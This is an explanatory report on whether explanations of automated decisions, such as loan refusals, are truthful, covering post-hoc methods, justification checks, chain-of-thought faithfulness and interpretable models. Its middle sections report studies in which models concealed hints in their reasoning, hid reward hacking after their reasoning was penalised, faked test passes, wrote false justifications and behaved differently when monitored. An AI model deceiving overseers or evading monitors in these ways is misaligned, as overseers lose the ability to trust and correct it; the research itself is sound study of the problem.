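A reviewer who insists on a true account must also consider the incentives of whoever provides it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts cooperative settings with adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own model all want an informative explanation. A bank that refuses an applicant knows she may use its explanation against it, so it has an incentive to give her one she cannot contest.

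The methods give the bank many explanations to choose from. For one person in American census data, SHAP attributed much of a model's income prediction to age, while a counterfactual method gave the most weight to capital gains. On German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. All of them would be correct, and the bank could send whichever was least awkward for it. Explanations can also be deliberately misleading.

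Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision. Some letters are still worse than others, and the one that blames the phone applicant's defaults does badly on every test described earlier. The argument doesn't favour justifications either, because a bank has even more freedom in choosing those. A lending policy with thirty clauses will contain a ground for rejecting many applicants, and the model's behaviour doesn't limit which ground the bank can cite.

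### Limiting the provider's choice

A regulator could require the bank to fix its explanation method and settings in advance, as suggested earlier for public offices. But Bordt and colleagues point out that the explanations would still depend on the model, which the bank also chooses. Using breast cancer data, they found that the SHAP explanations of a model with 96 percent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels.

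This objection does not defeat the proposal. The choice of model affects every applicant, so a bank cannot easily tailor it to one dispute. The bank could still favour a model whose explanations seldom mention anything embarrassing.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes fixing the reasoning in advance. For a benefit claim, experts would specify which facts matter and how they bear on eligibility, in a network of probabilities. A language model would read the claimant's documents and propose values for the facts, and the network would infer eligibility from those values. A claimant could dispute a particular link in the network. This would largely close the gap between justification and computation, but nobody has yet tested the design at scale, and Leonelli describes the step from documents to network as unsolved.

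Giving a court or an auditor access to the model is a stronger safeguard. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) considers an auditor without that access, who sees only decisions and their explanations. To check an explanation that holds only for people similar to one applicant, she needs to see how the model treated others in the same small region. When a model uses many features, these regions are usually so small that she will find hardly anyone else in them, which makes the check practically impossible.

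An auditor who can run the model can invent similar applicants instead of waiting for them. Bordt and colleagues conclude that she should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for example for discrimination, using data she chooses herself. This is good advice for finding discrimination, but applicants still need the letters, because they have nothing else to go on when deciding whether to complain. The auditor can also test whether the reason in a letter was true. Bordt and colleagues warn that a full examination may need more staff and money than an auditor has. They add that a society unwilling to leave the provider any discretion would have to forbid such models and require simpler ones.

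### Holding the bank to its reason

A further safeguard uses a property of reasons themselves. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that a reason is normally a rule or principle "broader than the decision itself". A bank that refuses one person because she defaulted twice implies that two defaults count against other people too. A reviewer can hold the bank to this, and can do much of the work with the bank's records alone:

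1. Write the reason as a general rule with any exceptions the bank claims, such as "we refuse applicants with two defaults in the past year unless they have a guarantor".
2. Find all the other applicants whom the rule covers, including those whom the bank approved and those to whom it gave a different reason.
3. Calculate the share whom the bank refused, and compare this with its refusal rate for similar applicants without two defaults.
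4. Ask the bank to explain the approvals, and look for anything else that separates them from the refusals.

Suppose the rule covers 400 other applicants. If the bank refused 390 of them and can point to an unusual circumstance in each of the other ten cases, it does treat two defaults as a ground for refusal. If it refused only 120, or 30 percent, and refuses the same share of similar applicants without defaults, the defaults made no visible difference. The reviewer may then find that nearly all of the 120 had old phones.

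*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures that resemble this test. Consistency is the share of people given the same explanation who got the same decision. The paper's sufficiency measure is the share who got the same decision among everyone to whom the explanation applies, whatever explanation they received. A reviewer should use sufficiency, because a bank that sends its letter about defaults only to people it refuses will automatically score 100 percent on consistency.

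Dasgupta and colleagues also found that faithfulness can become impossible to verify when there are too many different explanations. A bank could exploit this by giving reasons so specific that each applies to only one person, such as two defaults on particular dates for particular amounts. The reviewer should therefore decide how general the reason has to be.

In many letters, the bank claims only that a factor counted against the applicant, which does not commit it to refusing everyone who shares that factor. To check this claim, the reviewer would need access to the model to see whether removing the factor improves people's scores. A bank may also change its policy. Babic and colleagues discuss a hospital that treats the sickest patients first and later switches to the poorest, and argue that the hospital should at least disclose the switch and the reason for it. Under the same condition,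 a bank could not abandon a stated reason as soon as it became inconvenient.

If the bank passes the test, its reason functions as a rule. The phone then matters much less to this refusal, because an applicant with the same two defaults and a newer phone would almost certainly have been refused too. The justification can then stand in for an account of the score, for the same reason as in a benefit case.

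### Checking justifications automatically

Public offices send too many letters to review by hand, so researchers have tried to automate the checks. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used a language model, OpenAI's o1, to translate the CalFresh regulations into logical rules, each linked to its source. They then extracted the agency's explanation, its decision and the facts from 50 published appeal decisions, ten for each of five topics such as income and residency. They translated these as well, then used a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

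The researchers created faulty examples by reversing the decision in each case and keeping the explanation. In the reversed version of the San Diego case, the man qualifies for benefits because his income is too high. The system distinguished original from reversed versions with 97.7 percent accuracy. It was worse at identifying which regulations a contradiction involved, with scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed regulations and false alarms.

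The accuracy was high because the test was easy. Agencies seldom cite too high an income as the reason for granting benefits. They are more likely to apply an outdated limit, overlook an exemption or get a fact wrong, and the experiment did not include such errors. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also treated all 50 original explanations as sound, although every one came from a decision that someone had contested.

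A more basic limitation is that statements can be consistent without proving anything. If a set of rules listed only the grounds for refusal, a letter refusing benefits because the applicant owned a bicycle would not contradict them. It would do so only if the rules also specified who must receive benefits. Brandes notes a similar limit in automated checks of decision records, which verify that the entries agree with one another but not that they are true.

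*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) tests whether justifications are complete. In its opening example, two answers correctly reject a claim. The first relies on a missed deadline but overlooks a valid waiver of that deadline. The second recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy does not cover it. Only the second answer justifies the rejection properly, but a test that checked only the result would pass both.

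Researchers gave six language models 904 problems about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions, and collected 86,784 answers. Another language model extracted the claims in each answer, and a program compared them with a reference list of the required conditions, rules and evidence. On average, 40.2 percent of the correct answers had an incomplete justification. The rate ranged from 24.8 percent for the best model to 76.7 percent for the worst. Asking the models to state every ground for an answer reduced the average by only one or two percentage points.

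Zhao and colleagues then asked 18 automated evaluators, 15 of them language models, to tell complete justifications from incomplete ones when the answer was correct. Guessing would rate a complete justification above an incomplete one 50 percent of the time, and the best evaluator did so about 57 percent of the time. One evaluator accepted 98 percent of the complete justifications but caught only 10 percent of the incomplete ones. An evaluator the researchers trained for the task reached 69 percent.

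The 40.2 percent figure does not mean that this many justifications were unsound. An answer that shows a claim fails on one condition may prove the result, but the benchmark can still count it as incomplete for omitting other required conditions. This stricter standard is still the useful one for the family that applied for public housing, because it would require the letter to mention both the assets and the home. An office that relied on one of the existing evaluators to approve its letters would have little protection against omitting either fact.

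## Can a language model's own account of its decision serve as the reasons?

A bank could also have a single language model read the phone applicant's file, decide on the loan and write its own reasons. The model's letter would read more like an official's reasons than a SHAP ranking does, and would cost almost nothing extra. The bank would still have to find out whether the letter described what produced the refusal.

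A language model can supply two such texts. One is the reasoning it writes before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The other is a self-explanation, which it writes when someone asks afterwards why it gave that answer. (When a language model explains another system's refusal, as in Arunkumar V's tests, the text is not a self-explanation, because the model did not make the decision.)

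A language model generates text piece by piece and calculates each piece from all the text before it, so reasoning written before the answer can affect the answer. The applicant's file is also part of that earlier text, so the phone can affect the answer directly, whatever the reasoning contains. A self-explanation is written after the answer and cannot affect it. The model produces it as a likely continuation of a file, a refusal and the question "why?". Models learn from texts that contain many sensible reasons for refusing loans, and ordinary training does not check whether the reason a model gives matches the calculation behind the refusal.

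Either text may still be true. To find out how often it is, researchers need to know at least one real cause of an answer, so they create one.

### Planting a cue

The standard experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
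3. Select the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue suggested.
4. Count how many of the accompanying texts mention the cue.

Only the cue has changed, so it probably caused the switch. Models sometimes change their answers at random, so careful researchers also repeat the question without the cue. A text that does not mention the cue leaves out something that determined the answer.

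*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made this experiment well known. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 answered questions from 13 tasks, with cues in the prompts that suggested an answer. One cue was a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, and another was a remark that the user thought a particular answer was right. The models often followed the cue to a wrong answer. The remark had the largest effect, lowering GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 36 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models defended the wrong answers on the merits. Of 426 explanations supporting an answer the cue had suggested, only one mentioned the cue.

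Those models wrote reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. Developers later trained "reasoning models" to work through problems at length before answering, and it seemed possible that this reasoning would be more truthful. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two of them. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. A reviewer would particularly want to know about one of the hints, which told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude's reasoning mentioned that hint in 41 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in only 19 percent.

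Anthropic also trained a model on harder problems, expecting it to rely more on its written reasoning and so to write more truthfully. The model mentioned the hint more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time. In some cases they wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead. A bank's letter about the applicant's two defaults could give a false reason in the same way, even if no one at the bank intended to deceive her.

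### How much the rates depend on the test

*Lie to Me* (2026), a replication, found a much higher rate for one of the same models, DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning acknowledged the hint 74.8 percent of the time. The paper gives three likely reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the company that served the model may have updated it, and its automated judge counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgements. Even at this rate, about a quarter of the reasoning texts left out a hint that had changed the answer.

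The third reason matters most for anyone who has to judge a letter. As *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) points out, a text can pass the usual test by mentioning the cue once and then arguing for the answer on other grounds, without ever recording a decision to follow the cue. A letter that notes "the application came from an older phone" and then blames the defaults would pass in this way. The paper therefore counts only texts that record such a decision, and uses three rates:

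- the cue-following rate (CFR), the share of cases with a cue in which the answer follows it;
- the verbalized commitment rate (VCR), the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision to follow it;
- the unverbalized adoption rate, the share of all cases with a cue in which the answer follows it and the reasoning does not record this.

The third rate, the unverbalized adoption rate, equals CFR × (1 − VCR). Suppose a bank takes 200 applications that its model approves and changes the phone in each to an old one. The model now refuses 60 of them, and its reasoning cites the phone as a reason in 15 of the 60. The CFR is 30 percent, the VCR is 25 percent, and the unverbalized adoption rate is 0.30 × 0.75 = 22.5 percent, or 45 applicants. If the phone had changed only four decisions and the reasoning had cited it in one, the VCR would still be 25 percent, but only three applicants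 would have received a misleading account.

So a published rate for a model on exam questions is weak evidence of how truthful a bank's letters are. The bank would have to run the experiment on its own applications, with cues that could plausibly affect its decisions.

### Comparing the stated influences with the real ones

A planted cue tests for one influence that the researchers chose. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) looks for influences already in the question. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a person's age, occupation or symptoms, and writes realistic versions of the question in which one concept changes. The researchers run the model being tested many times on each version to estimate how much the concept affects its answers. They also count how often its explanations name that concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is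 the correlation between these two measures, so it is high when the explanations mostly name the concepts that affect the answers most.

A simplified version for a bank's screening model might produce these invented figures:

| Concept | Change in refusal rate when only this concept changes | Share of explanations that name it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 60 points | 0% |
| Income | 10 points | 70% |
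| Defaults | 5 points | 90% |

The correlation is −0.99, close to the worst possible score. Anyone who read a single explanation would find it entirely reasonable.

In one of Matton and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 helped choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Its explanations cited the candidates' skills and other traits, but swapping their genders affected its choice. The researchers also found other hidden social biases, as well as explanations on medical questions that misstated which evidence had mattered.

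The method suits screening decisions because it needs no access to the model's internals and shows which influence the text omits. However, it can test only the concepts that the second language model lists. If that model overlooked the phone, the explanations about income and defaults might receive a good score.

### A penalty that changed the writing

A developer who sees such results might try to train the model to write better explanations. An accident at Google shows how this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) introduced the company's safety work on a new model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave the details. A penalty for "reward hacking", in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task properly, had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning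 as well.

Google estimated the effect by analysing a small training run that was not part of any released model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of words about such shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

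If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there would be 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned in the reasoning would fall only from 89 to 80. The vocabulary shrank much faster than the number of mentioned shortcuts, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the ones it still mentioned. The penalty was probably the cause, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where training no longer took the reasoning into account.

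One small run cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a similar result from OpenAI in 2025. Penalising a model's reasoning reduced cheating but did not end it, and the reasoning text no longer mentioned cheating.

The same thing could happen to reasons for decisions. Suppose a compliance officer rejects every draft letter that mentions a phone, and the bank trains its model on her verdicts. The model can get more letters approved either by ignoring phones when it decides or by not mentioning them. Her verdicts reward both equally because she sees only the letters. If phones help the model predict repayment and another part of the training rewards accurate predictions, the model does better by still using phones and leaving them out of the letters. The letters would then pass every review while the model still refused people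 because of their phones. Training on the decisions themselves, for example by penalising the model whenever swapping the phone changes its answer, avoids this because the model cannot escape the penalty just by changing what it writes.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

Even without such a penalty, the text may leave out the decisive step because the model did not need to write it. Two recent reports suggest that this is becoming more common.

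The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives their figures for mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

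OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, finds that models get better at reasoning without writing as they improve at their basic training task, predicting the next piece of text. Some changes to a model's design improve this ability further. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence that the ability improves with prediction, and wants developers to publish how closely the two are related in their own models. Since developers pursue better prediction for its own sake, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

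A model that can solve a 40-minute competition problem without writing out its reasoning can also weigh an income, two defaults and a phone that way, because a loan decision needs far less thought. Its written explanation could be accurate, but the model did not need to write it to reach the decision.

Models are also getting better at controlling what their reasoning contains. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found them surprisingly bad at this, and they did worse the more they reasoned before answering. When AISI researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models managed this better than older ones, though rarely over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the models did this on explicit instruction and that the study does not report how often it happens in ordinary use. Developers may also miss the ability. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger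 control over its reasoning than any current model, but nobody noticed at its release because the relevant test did not yet exist.

It is hard to keep something out of a very long text, but the reasoning behind a loan refusal usually runs to only a few hundred words, so that difficulty gives the applicant little protection.

### When a model has to write out its steps

When a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out steps, those steps contain at least part of the real calculation. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, and *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models.

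The replication used two kinds of hint. The simple hint stated an answer in a block of data attached to the question. The complex hint required the model to calculate the answer, with A standing for 0, B for 1 and so on. The researchers first selected 60 questions that each model could answer correctly without help, so that it would not follow a hint merely because it was stuck. Dhoot, who carried out the replication, reports that models readily followed the simple hints, even incorrect ones, but had to write out the calculation when a hint required one. A reader could then see that they had used the hint.

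This is good evidence that written reasoning can be informative, but it offers the phone applicant little help. The phone resembles a simple hint, since a model can react to it without calculating anything. The same is true of a name, a postcode or a gap in employment, which are the factors an investigator of discrimination would most want to find. The result is more useful for a case such as a benefit claim, where the model has to add up several sources of income over different periods and compare the total with a limit. If the model cannot do this without writing out the sums, a claimant can check them for a mistake, although better models will need to write out fewer of them.

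A reviewer can test whether the reasoning steps mattered in a particular case. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes earlier experiments that cut the reasoning short or removed steps to see whether the model still needed them. Its own experiments insert errors into the reasoning and track how the rest of the text and the answer change. For the phone applicant, a reviewer could replace "she has defaulted twice" with "she has never defaulted" and let the model continue from there. If it still refused her, the sentence about the defaults probably did not decide the case. If it approved her, the sentence could change the result, though the phone might still explain why the model wrote that sentence.

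Written reasoning can also be useful when it is incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning generally caught more misbehaviour than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more revealing. In OpenAI research described by Naru News, a monitor that saw only a coding model's actions caught 60 percent of the cases in which the model ended its tests early to fake a pass. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, it caught 95 percent. Such monitoring can use any sign of trouble across many cases, but an applicant needs the right reason to be in the single letter they receive.

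### Whether self-explanations predict later answers

A self-explanation might omit some causes and still help a reader predict how the model will treat other cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a predictor a model's answer to one question and asking it to predict the model's answer to a slightly altered one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. If the predictor is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 76 percent with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 20 percent.

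Across 18 models and about 7,000 altered questions, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those that other models, including stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. Since an outside model can write equally plausible reasons, the extra benefit suggests that the explanations draw on some information about the model's own behaviour. But most of the error remained, and the researchers judged 5 to 15 percent of the explanations to be badly misleading.

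Models do worse when the explanation has to be exact. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to alter a case enough to change their own answer. The models usually succeeded, but with far larger changes than necessary. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, they typically proposed one too small to change the answer. An applicant who needs an income of €1,200 might be told she needs €3,000, or that €1,050 would be enough. The bank could avoid this by running the model on altered applications and reporting the results.

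### Training for more informative reasoning

Researchers had reported that a model's written reasoning becomes more informative early in training that rewards only correct answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that this happens only with some training data, and that diverse data are important. A bank that trained a model only on past loan files could not count on the improvement.

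Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a more direct method, which rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. Nobody has to label reasoning as good or bad, and the model does not learn from a monitor's verdicts, so the method avoids the kind of pressure that caused trouble in Google's run. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one of them through training against a monitor. Monitoring improved for all three, and in models whose reasoning had not degraded, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict.

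However, reasoning can predict an answer without stating its cause. Suppose the phone determines every decision, and the model writes "her defaults are too serious" whenever it is about to refuse and "her defaults are minor" whenever it is about to approve. The text predicts the answer perfectly and would receive the highest reward, though it never mentions the phone. The method should help most against reasoning that is vague, compressed or inconsistent with the answer. To find out whether it also reduces false reasons, researchers would have to combine it with planted cues or with changes to the concepts in a case.

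### When the model screens an application

When a language model refuses an applicant, the text it produces is a reasonable guess at the cause. The text is most useful when it includes an improper reason, such as "this phone suggests a poor credit risk". A reviewer then has good grounds to investigate, since the model could have explained the refusal without inventing such a reason. Leaving out the phone is very weak evidence that it played no part.

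A lender in the United States must accurately describe the factors that its system actually considered or scored, and a European lender must explain the procedure it actually applied. A bank that copied the model's account into its letter would have no basis for believing that it had met either standard. The bank could instead treat the account as a list of possible reasons, test them by rerunning the application with details changed, as with any other model, and state the reasons that the results support. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the bank would need to run each version many times. If the model refused the applicant in 48 of 50 runs with her own phone and in 3 of 50 with a newer one, the letter would have to mention the phone.

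The tests should look as much as possible like ordinary applications. AISI researchers found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技.

A language model's explanation can serve more easily as a justification for a decision than as a true account of how the model reached it, provided that an official checks the explanation against the file and the lending policy and adopts the reason as her own. This works only if she sometimes disagrees with the model instead of signing every draft, which is easy to do when the text is fluent.

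A bank could also have one run of the model extract the relevant facts from the application, and have a second run, or an ordinary program, decide from that extract alone. The phone could then affect the decision only through the extract. This might still happen, for example, if the first run described the same two defaults as "serious" for owners of old phones and "isolated" for everyone else. An extract limited to figures and dates would leave much less room for this, and the applicant could check every entry.

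## Can the model's actual computation be reported for one decision?

If a language model only extracts the figures from an application and a simple program makes the decision, the bank may not need a separate explanation method, because anyone can read the program to see how it reached its result. If a neural network makes the decision, researchers can try to trace what the network computed as it processed the application. SHAP and LIME don't trace the computation in either case, because they work from the scores a model gives to altered inputs.

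### Reading the reasons off a simple model

Suppose a bank uses a traditional scorecard with a pass mark of 60 points, and an applicant with two recent defaults gets 48:

| Factor | Her record | Her points | Maximum | Average of those just approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults in the past year | 2 | 5 | 30 | 12 |
| Monthly income | €900 | 12 | 25 | 21 |
| Employment | Stable job | 20 | 20 | 13 |
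| Credit history | 4 years | 11 | 25 | 14 |
| Total | | 48 | 100 | 60 |

The whole computation is the sum of her points, so she can check each entry against her own records and redo the addition. If the scorecard gives 18 points for a single default, she can also work out that one default fewer would have raised her score to 61 points, enough for approval.

A readable model leaves no doubt about what it computed, but the bank still has to decide which factor to call the main reason, and the answer depends on the comparison it chooses. The applicant lost the most points on her defaults when measured against the maximum score. Compared with applicants who were barely approved, she was 9 points behind on income and 7 behind on defaults, which makes income the main reason.

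A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces each column of points with a curve:

score = *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(defaults) + *f*₃(employment) + *f*₄(credit history)

Suppose the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0, and the curves give this applicant −0.8 for income and −0.6, +0.5 and +0.3 for the other factors. Her score is −0.6. If the income curve reaches −0.1 at €1,200, an applicant with that income and an otherwise identical file scores 0.1 and gets the loan. The curve can be steep at low incomes and flat at high ones, which a single weight for income cannot express. Some additive models also include functions of two factors at once, such as income and debt, which a reader can inspect as a contour map. If a combination of factors contributes to a refusal, the bank can report it as a joint reason.

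### Rudin's argument for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for using such models. It argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be a copy of it, and if people could read the copy, they would not need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a reader cannot tell whether a particular decision is one of those cases.

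An explanation can also match most of a model's predictions without describing how the model computes them. Rudin describes a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the datasets she has used, so a rule based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model never uses race. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to the scores from COMPAS, the risk program in the Loomis case, and concluded that the program depended on race. Rudin thinks that inference was a mistake of this kind.

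The argument works best against simplified copies that are supposed to describe a whole model. A statement about a single decision can be exactly true of an opaque model. If the bank reruns the phone applicant's file with a newer phone and the model approves her, then it is true, though incomplete, to say that changing the phone would have changed the decision.

Rudin's comparison with COMPAS is harder to answer. She reports that three rules, using only a person's age and number of past crimes, predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Loomis could have applied those rules to himself in the courtroom. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if people mistype 1 percent of them, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. Judges may also not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, whereas anyone reading the three rules would immediately see that they ignore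 it too. Rudin suggests that one reason such programs survive is that a company can charge for a secret model, but hardly for three rules that anyone can copy.

### How much accuracy a readable model loses

According to Rudin, a bank doesn't have to give up accuracy to get a model it can read if its data are arranged in tables with meaningful columns. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results and correcting the mistakes they found in the data.

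Recent comparisons support a more cautious version of her claim. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested a deliberately simple additive model on six tabular benchmarks. It was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those that include pairs of factors. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that a neural network designed to be readable beat other readable models on nearly all the datasets tested. The network matched XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on two datasets and did slightly worse on another.

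The loss depends on the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worse when the outcome depends on many factors acting together, but stay competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Choosing a readable model also takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, the researchers could largely tell from a dataset's characteristics which methods would do well. The methods that explicitly searched for the shortest models took much longer to train.

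Opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to handle tables, scored an average of 0.854 across 49 classification datasets, while XGBoost scored 0.828. The comparison did not include a readable model, but one that only matches XGBoost would probably now trail the best opaque model by a few hundredths on similar data.

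A gap of that size could matter to a bank with a million customers and to the applicants the bank would wrongly refuse, but it is small enough that a bank can't assume the gap exists. A bank that says it needs an opaque model should be able to show how much worse a readable one performs on the bank's own applications. Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, despite working on many in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

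### Readable models that nobody can read

A model with a readable form can still be hard to interpret. Koike points out that the contour maps learned by popular additive models are often so irregular, with sharp local bumps, that a practitioner cannot interpret them or check them against what is known about the subject. For example, an income curve that dips between €1,140 and €1,160 describes the model correctly, but a loan officer cannot tell whether the dip reflects something real. Koike addresses this by restricting every map to the shape of a single lopsided bell. Koike also finds a trade-off between accuracy and the number of maps a person must inspect.

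A scorecard's inputs can also be meaningless to the applicant. It might award 25 points for "segment 14", a category that another algorithm produced by sorting customers into groups. The applicant could add up her points without learning why she was refused. A score bought from a credit agency has the same effect if the agency keeps its method secret. *XNNTab* breaks a neural network's internal activity into simpler features, so its readability depends on whether people can find a meaning for each one. Rudin's claim about accuracy assumes meaningful inputs, so it doesn't support a scorecard built on segments.

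Models that explain a prediction by pointing to similar past cases can fail in this way too. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that such explanations suit medicine and law, where practitioners already compare new cases with old ones. A bank could tell the applicant that seven of the ten past borrowers most like her failed to repay. But if a neural network determined which borrowers were most like her, that part of the decision would still be opaque.

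Leonelli objects that Rudin's advice comes from a time when organisations could still choose between a readable model and an opaque one, whereas language models are now built into many institutions and cannot be replaced with decision trees. This is true of tasks such as reading letters and medical reports. It is less convincing for the decision itself, because a bank that needs a language model to read an application can still add up the applicant's points without one.

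### Tracing the computation inside a network

If the bank does use a neural network, it could record every multiplication that led to the refusal, but the record would be a list of billions of numbers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to turn such a record into a diagram called an attribution graph. The units in the diagram are patterns inside the network. The researchers call them features, but this report calls them "internal features" to avoid confusion with inputs such as income. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

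1. The researchers train a substitute for part of the model. The substitute has up to 30 million internal features, few of which are active at any moment, and many respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.
2. They fit the substitute to one prompt. They copy the original model's attention, which determines what information moves between words, and add a correction wherever the substitute's values are off. On this prompt, the two now produce identical outputs.
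3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the answer. A contribution is the feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection.
4. They delete the parts with little influence on the answer and group related features by hand. The graph for this prompt leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. A weaker shortcut runs straight from Dallas to Austin.
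5. They test the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The last step is essential because the graph describes the substitute model, which may reach the same answer as the original in a different way. Across many prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of switching the first one off in the original model. That is good support for the graphs in general, but any particular arrow could still be wrong.

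A medical example comes closer to a decision about a person. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom to check. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed that her pregnancy, followed by her blood pressure, most strongly activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which would point to a gallbladder problem. In another case, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, they could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed the two likely diagnoses against each other.

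### How the model added 36 and 59

An addition problem shows most clearly how a traced computation can differ from a model's own account. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. In the graph, one path estimated the total as near 92. A separate path computed that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed to 98, which has a different last digit but roughly the same size.

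When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again with this question in the conversation and found the same two paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums by a different process.

Carrying the 1 does give 95, so the stated method is a valid and plausible justification, but it isn't how the model got the answer. Planted-cue experiments can show that a written account omits an influence, while this trace also shows what the model did instead. In another traced example, the model started from a target answer and worked backwards to invent an intermediate result that would lead to it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) tries to turn such comparisons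 into a routine check by tracing selected steps of a model's written reasoning.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model did.

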